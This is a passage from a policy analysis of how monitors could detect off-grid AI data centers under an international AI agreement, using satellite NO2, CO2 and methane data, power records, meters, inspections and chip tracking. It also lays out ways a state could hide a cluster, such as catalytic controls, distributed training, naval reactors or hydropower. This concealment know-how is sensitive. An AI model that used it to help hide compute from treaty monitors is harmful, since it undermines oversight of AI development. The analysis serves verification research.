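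Qiang and colleagues instead used four months of data at a time. For each TEMPO scan, they subtracted the average NO2 10 to 20 km from the plant from the average within 5 km, then compared this difference with the same day and hour in the two previous years. From April to July 2026, the difference rose by an amount equal to 49% of the earlier average over the plant. They calculate that the method could detect about 100 kg an hour at Southaven, or 150 kg if it had to succeed 80% of the time. They don't give a limit for TROPOMI, but applying their formula to their TROPOMI results gives about 70 kg an hour, compared with 100 for TEMPO.

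The same study allows a rough estimate of the detection limit in cleaner air. The smallest change that the method could reliably detect was about half as large at Abilene as at Southaven, and about a quarter as large in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building its Hyperion data center. If a kilogram of NOx has the same effect everywhere, the limits at those sites would be about 80 and 40 kg an hour. The limit for a smaller source near Memphis might also be lower than 150 kg an hour, because some of the variation in the 2026 data came from the plant itself. In 2025, before the turbines arrived, the equivalent figure was about 65 kg an hour.

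The table uses limits of 40 to 80 kg an hour for clean air and 100 to 150 kg an hour for the edge of a city. Both ranges assume that the monitor knows where to look and has several months of data.

| Site | NOx, kg an hour | Detectable in clean air? | Detectable near a city? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference cluster, water injection | 54–99 | Borderline | Probably not |
| Reference cluster, catalytic controls or fuel cells | 3–8 | No | No |
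| 1 GW site, water injection | 360–660 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 GW site, catalytic controls or fuel cells | 20–50 | Borderline at best | No |

The two satellite studies support the last row. Qiang and colleagues found no clear increase at Abilene, where the turbines have catalytic controls. Gauld and colleagues write that their method couldn't detect Southaven if it emitted about 47 kg an hour, which is what they expect from the permanent plant under its permit. If xAI replaces its temporary turbines and meets that permit, a plant of more than 1 GW will probably disappear from the NO2 maps.

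### Carbon dioxide and methane

Carbon dioxide would be a better measure of a cluster's size than NO2, because catalytic controls don't remove it and it rises in proportion to the fuel burned. But it is very hard to detect against the background. If the reference cluster's plume were 2 km wide in a wind of 3 meters per second, it would raise the amount of carbon dioxide above each square meter by only about 0.05%. If the cluster used water injection, the NO2 in the same plume could roughly double the amount normally found over Southaven.

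NASA's OCO-2, one of the most precise carbon dioxide satellites, has pixels of about 1.3 by 2.3 km and errors of roughly 0.1 to 0.3% in a single reading. It couldn't reliably detect the reference cluster even in clean air. A 1 GW site would raise the carbon dioxide level by almost 0.4%, which might be detectable in clean air if the satellite passed over the plume. But OCO-2 measures only a strip about 10 km wide, so it misses most places most of the time. In a city, traffic and other sources would make the plume harder to distinguish.

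Researchers have used satellites to measure carbon dioxide from individual coal plants, but these emit much more than the reference cluster would. WPLN reports that Tennessee's largest coal plant, Cumberland, emitted about 9.4 million tons in 2023, almost 14 times as much as the cluster would in a year.

Methane is a more promising signal if the cluster runs on piston engines. *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather, 2026) uses the EPA's figure that about 2.8% of the methane entering these engines leaves unburned. The reference cluster's engines would burn about 25 metric tons of gas an hour, so about 700 kg of methane would escape each hour. This loss cancels the engines' efficiency advantage over simple-cycle turbines. Hausfather estimates that the engines cause 740 kg of carbon dioxide-equivalent emissions per megawatt-hour, compared with 705 kg for the turbines.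 Both figures include leaks from wells and pipelines, which a monitor at the data center wouldn't detect.

Several satellites can measure methane in much finer detail than TROPOMI. *Multi-Sensor Methane Mapping in a Unified Framework* (2026) compares three of them, Tanager-1, EnMAP and PRISMA, which have pixels of about 30 meters. The most sensitive methane satellites can detect roughly 100 kg an hour from a single leak in good conditions. The cluster's 700 kg an hour would come from dozens or hundreds of exhaust pipes, which would dilute the plume, but the most sensitive satellites should still be able to detect it. A 1 GW site with engines would release about 4,700 kg an hour and be much easier to detect, even near a city.

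A methane plume is poor evidence of a data center. Compressor stations on gas pipelines use similar engines, and wells and pipelines leak methane. Many on-site power projects are in gas-producing regions, where such plumes are common. Operators mainly point these satellites at sites they choose in advance, so the satellites are better for checking a known site than for finding a new one.

A turbine site should emit little methane. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* presents a video of exhaust at Colossus 1 as evidence that the site was emitting methane. This is weak evidence because a video of a plume doesn't show how much methane the plume contains.

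### The Memphis study

The first widely reported satellite study of an AI cluster's exhaust couldn't separate the effect of the cluster's turbines from that of a neighboring power plant. At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, compared NO2 over South Memphis before and after June 2024, when xAI began installing turbines at Colossus 1. They used public data from NASA and the European Space Agency. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) reports that average concentrations rose by 3%, while peak concentrations rose by 79% immediately around the data center and by 9% in Boxtown, a nearby neighborhood. SELC dates the peak episodes to late 2024.

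The researchers, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun, wrote that the changes probably reflected both xAI's turbines and increased use of the Allen power plant. The two sites are only about 1.7 km apart, less than the width of a pixel, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their emissions. Qiang and colleagues found an increase at Colossus 1 that was barely distinguishable from zero, and for the same reason they didn't attribute it to xAI.

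Weather also affects NO2 levels. Gauld and colleagues found that the highest NO2 level near Southaven was about 20% lower in the spring and summer of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, when average winds were about a quarter weaker. The plant there did not exist in either period. Weather alone could easily cause an average increase of 3%. The 79% rise in peaks is more striking, but a few still days could raise peak values a lot. xAI's turbines very likely added NO2 to the air, but this study can't show how much.

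The evidence from Southaven is much stronger because Qiang and colleagues tested other explanations. The increase grew as xAI added turbines, followed the wind direction, and fell by half within about 4 km of the plant. The two nearest power plants, which report hourly emissions to the EPA, would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the increase.

Ground monitors contributed little. The nearest recently active official NO2 monitors were 25 and 28 km from the plant, too far to show the increase. Scientific American describes private monitors around a resident's home, where fine particles exceeded the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time over four months. The readings couldn't show how much of the pollution came from the turbines. An instrument inside each stack would show this. The permit for the permanent plant requires continuous NOx monitoring, but the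 temporary turbines don't have it.

### Finding a cluster that nobody has reported

Qiang and colleagues also ran the closest thing yet to a blind search for an off-grid cluster. Without using the locations of any sources, a computer program scanned TEMPO data for the whole contiguous United States for places where NO2 was higher than in the two previous years and stayed high for several months. Southaven ranked first or second in all 52 usable versions of the search for April to July. Whenever it ranked second, the top result was at a wildfire in Colorado.

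TEMPO can therefore find an unknown cluster as well as confirm a suspected one, at least if it is as large and dirty as Southaven. The search worked because it looked for changes from earlier years. When the researchers ranked places by how much their NO2 exceeded that of their surroundings in 2026, Southaven came only ninth, behind long-standing industrial centers. A monitor without several years of earlier data would have had many more candidate sites to check.

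The reference cluster would be harder to pick out than Southaven. With water injection and the more efficient turbines, it would emit about a quarter as much NOx, so its signal should be about a quarter as strong. A signal of that size is only slightly larger than the biggest increase the researchers found in the 15 other cities they checked for April to July. The cluster might appear on a list of places worth checking, but probably not at the top.

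TROPOMI could be used for the same kind of search in countries that TEMPO doesn't cover. Southaven also ranked first in TROPOMI data among the 656 urban locations in the national comparison, though that comparison covered only chosen places, not the whole map. The 2022 study of ships shows that TROPOMI can detect quite small moving sources against the clean background of the sea. The researchers matched plumes to ships using the ships' own position signals, which an undeclared cluster wouldn't provide.

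A plume, like a steady flow of gas, doesn't identify an AI cluster, and satellites also detect it late. The first turbines reached Southaven in August 2025, but the satellite data didn't show a clear increase until December by one study's method and May 2026 by the other's. The October flight over the plant had already shown turbines running there.

An operator could avoid this kind of detection cheaply by fitting catalytic systems to its generators. Qiang and colleagues estimate that these systems would cost about $97 million in 2019 dollars for 891 MW of new turbines. At that rate, fitting them to all 260 MW of the reference cluster's generators would cost about $28 million, roughly a week of the cluster's estimated revenue. But the systems would make the plant easier to recognize in photographs. The NAACP describes the ones at Southaven as large, boxy ducts with stacks at least three stories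 high.

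## How far does off-grid power weaken checks on an AI agreement?

Off-grid power defeats a check that relies only on grid data, but few plans for verifying an AI agreement depend heavily on grid data. Losing that data probably matters most for clusters of a few tens of megawatts. A utility might have noticed a cluster of that size as an unusual new customer, while a private power plant for it could be mistaken for one that serves a factory. A much larger cluster needs a plant that is hard to hide, and a much smaller one would hardly stand out on the grid anyway.

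### What power data can catch

Most plans for checking an AI agreement start with each state declaring its AI data centers. The other states then check that the list is accurate and complete. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, states that a site's power use reveals very little about what it is computing, but that power data can help a monitor find data centers missing from the list.

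States may refuse to share this data, because a detailed map of the grid would also help an attacker. Harack and colleagues suggest that a computer system that both sides trust could compare a state's grid data with its rival's estimates and release only the result. But the rival could choose its estimates so that the results revealed more about the grid than the two sides had agreed to share, and the monitored state could learn how much its rival already knew.

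An off-grid cluster wouldn't appear in the grid data. The comparison could still reveal it if the rival included power plants it had seen in satellite images and the system flagged any that the other state hadn't declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that monitors account for the work AI chips do, rather than for electricity. Electricity has many uses, and moving it takes less infrastructure than generating it, so a monitor may struggle to trace everything a power plant supplies. AI chips are much more specialized. Because a determined state could get around satellite images and inspections of suspect sites, the paper treats these as supplements to stronger checks.

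Scher and Thiergart list off-grid generation as something intelligence agencies could watch, but they doubt that power use would expose a state that spread its chips across many sites. In their example, 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each train one model together. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. Even if using 20 sites cost 30% more than using one, a government set on breaking an agreement could afford it. Harack and colleagues also assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, so they want checks to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

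A state that split its training across 20 sites of 6 MW each would gain very little by going off-grid, because a 6 MW customer doesn't stand out to a utility anyway. Distributed training is therefore a bigger problem for power monitoring than off-grid supply is. But using 20 sites has drawbacks for the violator, since it involves more workers and gives a monitor 20 chances to find something wrong.

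### Is it easy to hide a cluster of any size?

Koopmanschap and Barten write that off-grid generation makes concealment fairly easy "at any scale", but they mean concealment from power monitoring alone. They conclude that a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal from all methods combined.

The table lists their findings on size alongside the fuel and generators an off-grid site would need, scaled from the reference cluster. They assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent instead of this report's 1.5 kW, so their counts of data centers cover sites above 10, 1 and 0.1 MW. The counts come from a 2023 study and are probably too low.

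| H100-equivalents | Load | Gas per day, cubic feet | Generators, including spares | Data centers this size or larger worldwide | Can a monitor find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 34 million | 260 MW | Not given | Yes |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 3.4 million | 26 MW | 335–1,325 | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 340,000 | 2.6 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Much harder |
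| 100 | 0.15 MW | 34,000 | 0.26 MW | 10,000–30,000 | Not realistically |

Koopmanschap and Barten write that a monitor can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operator actively conceals the site, though they regard this range as very uncertain. This means that failing to find such a facility wouldn't prove that none existed, not that one would probably escape detection.

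The claim about power monitoring is correct if the monitor has only utility records and the operator never asks for a grid connection. Commercial developers often do ask, as xAI did for Colossus 2, but a government hiding a cluster could avoid leaving such a record.

The words "at any scale" are harder to defend when the monitor can also look for the power plant. A 150 MW gas plant needs a pipeline or dozens of fuel trucks a day, and its turbines are easy to recognize in a sharp satellite image. A 15 MW plant needs about a tenth as much fuel and perhaps one or two turbines. It would emit at most about 10 kg of NOx an hour, far below what satellites can detect, and could probably qualify for a minor-source air permit in the United States. Factories, hospitals and university campuses have plants of similar size.

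Grid data is also less useful for finding small clusters, because more ordinary customers draw similar amounts of power. Inspectors therefore lose little evidence when the smallest clusters go off-grid. They lose the most useful grid records when the largest clusters do, but those clusters also leave the most evidence of other kinds.

Between these extremes, off-grid power weakens detection mainly by removing utility records as an independent check. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a building that looks ordinary from above may have an unusual electricity bill, and one with an ordinary bill may look unusual from above. Suppose that a search of satellite images and a search of utility records would each find 80% of hidden clusters, and that their misses are unrelated. Together they would miss only 4%. If the clusters go off-grid, the image search alone would miss 20%, unless the power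 plants make them easier to spot. To make up the loss, the plants would have to raise the image search's success rate from 80% to 96%. A row of large turbines could plausibly do that, but a few engines inside a building are much less likely to.

### How small a cluster must a monitor find?

The answer depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. At the reference cluster's rate of about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, the smallest cluster that could reach each limit would be:

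| Limit on a training run | H100s to reach it in 100 days | Load | H100s to reach it in a year | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.4 MW | 80 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 4.4 MW | 810 | 1.2 MW |
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | 440 MW | 81,000 | 120 MW |

A violator using H100s would need a large power plant to exceed a limit of 10²⁷, and a monitor could still find plenty of evidence if that plant were off-grid. If the limit were 10²⁴, the cluster would draw about as much power as a large supermarket, and neither utility records nor satellite images would be likely to expose it. A treaty that Aaron Scher and others proposed in 2025 would go further and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which draw about 24 kW. Off-grid power would barely affect enforcement of such a rule, because inspectors couldn't enforce it with power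 data even if every cluster were on the grid.

More efficient chips shrink these loads. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the reference cluster's computing load would fall from 150 MW to 94 MW with chips one year newer than the H100, 37 MW with chips three years newer and 14 MW with chips five years newer. The doubling that Meta reported for the GB200, which NVIDIA announced two years after the H100, is somewhat less than the 2.6-fold gain the estimate implies over two years.

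Better training methods shrink the loads further. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of the same ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If both trends held, a model that needed 150 MW of H100s would need 31 MW a year later and about 6.5 MW a year after that.

Better chips and methods don't make the largest clusters smaller, because companies use them to build more capable models. If an agreement restricted only the most advanced AI, inspectors would still be looking for very large sites. They would have to look for smaller and smaller ones if the agreement tried to keep a particular ability out of reach, because that ability would take less computing over time. After a few years, a violator's power plant could be too small to attract attention, and the violator might not need one, because the utility would see nothing unusual if the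 site used grid power.

### What happens when off-grid plants are common?

A hidden cluster is easier to find when few other sites look like it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power may make off-grid plants seem normal.

Suppose that exactly one of a country's off-grid plants supplies a hidden cluster, that the plants look alike from outside, and that inspectors always recognize a cluster when they visit. If they choose plants at random, their chance of finding it is:

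chance of success = plants visited ÷ plants in total

For an 80% chance, inspectors must visit four of five plants, or 80 of 100. A country with 20 times as many similar plants needs 20 times as many inspections for the same confidence.

Evidence gathered from a distance can greatly reduce that number. For example, a test, perhaps combining thermal images with fuel records, might correctly flag the hidden cluster 90% of the time and wrongly flag 5% of the other plants. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a search of this kind.

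| Similar off-grid plants | Random visits for an 80% chance | Plants the test would flag, on average | Chance that a flagged plant is the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1.1 | 82% |
| 20 | 16 | 1.9 | 49% |
| 100 | 80 | 5.9 | 15% |

With 100 plants, inspectors who visited only the flagged ones would make about six visits instead of 80 and have a 90% chance of finding the cluster, but most of the operators they visited would be innocent. If an agreement allowed inspections only of sites that were more likely than not to be in violation, a flag would justify a visit in a country with five plants but not in one with 100.

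Splitting a cluster across several sites can make it easier or harder to detect. If ten of the 100 plants each supplied part of it, 15 random visits would give an 82% chance of finding at least one. But smaller sites have more lookalikes. If the ten were among 1,000 similar plants, inspectors would need about 150 visits for an 80% chance, and finding one site wouldn't necessarily lead them to the other nine.

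Judging by known projects, a foreign state searching for a hidden AI cluster would find the most lookalikes in the United States. A new private gas plant would attract more attention in a country that has only a few. Factories that generate their own power add to the number everywhere. China's aluminum industry, for example, has long run its own coal plants.

Off-grid AI data centers add to the sites that inspectors could mistake for hidden clusters only if the agreement doesn't require them to be declared. If states must declare every large AI cluster, inspectors can exclude the openly built ones when searching for hidden sites. Off-grid power plants at cryptocurrency mines, factories and data centers that don't use AI chips would still cause confusion. The spread of off-grid power is therefore a stronger reason to adopt broad reporting rules than to give up on detection.

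### Power without a gas plant

American developers mainly build gas plants, but a state with other priorities could choose a source that burns no fuel on site.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of naval reactors. The United States has at least 100, each able to generate tens to low hundreds of megawatts. One could supply the reference cluster for years without a pipeline, fuel trucks or exhaust gas. Scher and Thiergart expect it would be difficult but feasible for a state to set up hundreds of megawatts of power in secret.

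The reactor would still produce heat. At one-third efficiency, generating 150 MW of electricity would release 300 MW of waste heat, and the chips would release another 150 MW. The total of 450 MW is slightly more than the 430 MW from a cluster with gas turbines, and the site would need a lot of water or large cooling equipment to remove it. Very few countries could do this, since only six have operated nuclear-powered submarines. But those six include the United States, China and Russia, and an agreement without those three would be of limited use. The three would also be reluctant to let inspectors near naval reactors.

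A hydroelectric dam built to supply a single factory is another hard case, because it may have stood for decades before anyone put chips beside it. A monitor would find no new plant or fuel supply, but could estimate how much the dam generates:

power in kW = 9.81 × water flow in cubic meters per second × drop in meters × efficiency

A dam with a drop of 100 meters and an efficiency of 90% needs about 170 cubic meters of water per second to supply the reference cluster, which is the flow of a substantial river. If the dam generates more power than the factory could use, the monitor has reason to ask where the rest goes.

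The same comparison works for any power plant that a cluster shares with a factory. An aluminum smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per metric ton, so the reference cluster uses enough electricity in a year to make about 94,000 tons. If the cluster took its power from a smelter that normally made 500,000 tons a year, production would fall by almost a fifth, unless the owner also generated more power. An outsider might detect the drop from shipments of metal and raw materials. Factories whose electricity use varies more between products would be harder to check, and only an inspector with access to their records could do it well.

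Teague and colleagues think underground data centers and ones disguised as ordinary industrial buildings are more likely ways to evade an agreement than underwater ones, because technicians can reach the equipment much more easily and construction attracts less attention. Seismic sensors can detect underground activity, but Koopmanschap and Barten explain that they must be close to the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. Operators may also be able to dampen the vibrations. Scher and Thiergart note that a sensor that detects underground construction may not show whether it is a data center.

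These cases show a limit of searching for gas plants. Baker and colleagues reason that a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so a set of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part. Very good monitoring of gas turbines would deter companies and most governments, but a state with spare hydropower or a naval reactor program could avoid it.

### Could states require reports of on-site power?

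An agreement could require each state to report every generator above a certain size, what it supplies and whether it has a grid connection. The American survey of power plants leaves out islanded plants, so even the United States would need a new rule. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar registry for data centers, with 1 MW as a possible threshold, and estimate that it would cover thousands to tens of thousands of sites. A generator registry with the same threshold would probably be much longer, because many hospitals, factories and office buildings have backup generators of that size. A threshold of 10 MW would shorten the list but miss more small clusters.

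The reporting rule would lower the burden of proof, even though a state hiding a cluster would probably not report the cluster's power plant. The missing report would itself be a violation, so a monitor who finds an unexplained 150 MW plant could demand an explanation without first having to show that the plant supplies AI chips.

The usual objection to listing power plants is that an enemy could use the list to decide what to bomb. Baker and colleagues answer a similar objection about lists of data centers by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Large power plants are also visible from space, so a list would reveal more about what they supply than about where they are. Generators at secret military sites are a more serious problem, and states would probably insist on exempting them. Scher and Thiergart, like Harack and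 colleagues, advise governments to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, partly so that inspectors can visit the data centers later.

### What would a fuel meter add?

Once a state has declared a cluster and its power plant, a meter can help show whether the site has more chips than the state declared. Scher and Thiergart call this power accounting. The monitor works out how much electricity the declared chips should use and compares that with what the site uses.

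For example, if a state declared the reference cluster's 100,000 H100s, the site should burn about 34 million cubic feet of gas a day at full load. A reading of 40 million would mean the plant was generating about 176 MW. The extra 26 MW could supply more than 17,000 undeclared H100s.

That conclusion depends on knowing how efficient the generators are. If they turned 39% of the fuel's energy into electricity instead of 35%, the expected 34 million cubic feet would produce 167 MW, enough for an extra 11,000 H100s. A monitor who relied on the fuel meter alone could therefore miss a hidden cluster large enough that some agreements would ban it. An electricity meter on each generator would remove this error, and the fuel meter could then help check that nobody had tampered with the electricity meters or added another generator.

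Scher and Thiergart warn that the method becomes difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers. Chips also use less power when they are idle or capped, so an operator could hide the power use of undeclared chips by holding back declared ones. Metering works best alongside a count of the chips. It doesn't help with sites that the state hasn't declared, and fuel meters can't measure hydroelectric power.

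### How can a state show that a cluster is off?

An agreement might require a state to shut down some clusters completely. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the last resort when monitors can't tell what chips are doing, and would have monitors check continuously that the chips stay off. They argue that gathering chips in a few monitored buildings makes shutdown reliable, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from a single place.

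A zero reading on the utility meter shows that a site is drawing no power from the grid, but the site could still be running on its own power plant. Even an ordinary grid-connected data center has backup generators that might keep part of it going. The state would therefore need to declare every generator and battery at the site, and inspectors would need to seal or meter each one.

Shutdown should still be much easier to verify than a limit on use, because the monitor only has to distinguish a site using 150 MW from one using almost nothing, rather than from one using 176 MW. Thermal satellites can detect hot turbine stacks, and observers could watch for fuel deliveries. But a small part of the cluster could run on very little fuel, so the monitor would still need the seals and meters, along with cameras to check that nobody moved the chips to another site.

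### What could inspectors do?

Inspectors can answer questions that images and meters can't. For example, they can follow the cables from a power plant to see what it supplies. This may not require them to read any data or learn how a model works. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear facilities and visits them during construction to make sure there are no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues propose doing the same for AI data centers. At off-grid sites, these visits could also cover generators, fuel lines and cables leading off the property.

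When the evidence is unclear, Baker and colleagues also suggest that the monitor first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely and ask for more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, it would demand that some clusters be switched off during the investigation. This process would suit an unexplained private power plant well, because the owner may have an innocent reason for it and can often prove that easily, for instance by showing an inspector the nearby factory it powers.

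The main objections to inspections are cost and secrecy. Scher and Thiergart note that hundreds or thousands of data centers draw more than 5 MW, and some of them run classified government networks. They cite a 2024 estimate that AI used less than a fifth of all data center power, so most visits would have found no AI chips. That share has probably grown since, but the objection still applies if inspectors choose sites by power use alone. Inspectors also have to find the sites, and Baker and colleagues expect them to struggle when sites are well hidden or when training is spread across many small ones.

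A state could refuse an inspection. The refusal would be suspicious, but states also refuse inspections for ordinary military reasons, so the other side would have to decide how to respond without knowing the real reason.

### Why several researchers would rather track chips

A cluster can get its electricity from gas, diesel, coal, water, sunlight or a reactor, and dozens of companies make generators. Advanced AI chips come from far fewer sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that a monitor would have to watch. Chip tracking follows each chip from the factory to a registered data center, so it works the same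 way whether that data center is on or off the grid.

Chip tracking also works better for distributed training, since it covers 5,000 chips at one site as easily as 100,000. And it could make power monitoring more useful. If no new chips can reach hidden sites, a violator has to use chips made before the agreement, so its electricity use per operation stops falling. Five years later, the reference cluster would still need about 150 MW, rather than the 14 MW it might need with newer chips. Better training methods would still help the violator.

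People are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose staff interviews and programs to protect and reward whistleblowers, and count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Few of those people would know much about the power supply, but a state that built a private plant for a secret cluster would also need engineers, construction crews and equipment suppliers, any of whom could talk. Baker and colleagues make the same argument about underwater data centers, where trying to avoid satellites could mean hiring one of the few companies with the right experience. The argument is weaker for off-grid gas plants, because many companies can build one and most of the workers needn't know what it is for.

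Chip tracking also has a large gap, because nobody tracked most existing chips from the factory. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimates that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China in general and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could identify many of these owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

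Chip records and power plants are useful for detecting clusters of different sizes. A cluster of a million H100s would draw about 1.5 GW, and a monitor would have a good chance of seeing its power plant, which would be as large as xAI's in Southaven. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would account for only 0.5% of the world's advanced chips, so ownership records would have to be more than 99.5% complete to rule it out on their own.

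Searching for undeclared sites is most important when an agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if tracking of new chips works from then on, monitors only need to find the chips that already exist. Off-grid power would make that first search harder, because utilities would have no records of sites that had never connected to the grid. But satellite companies would have old images of many of these sites, and monitors could search those images for the months when an unexplained power plant was built.
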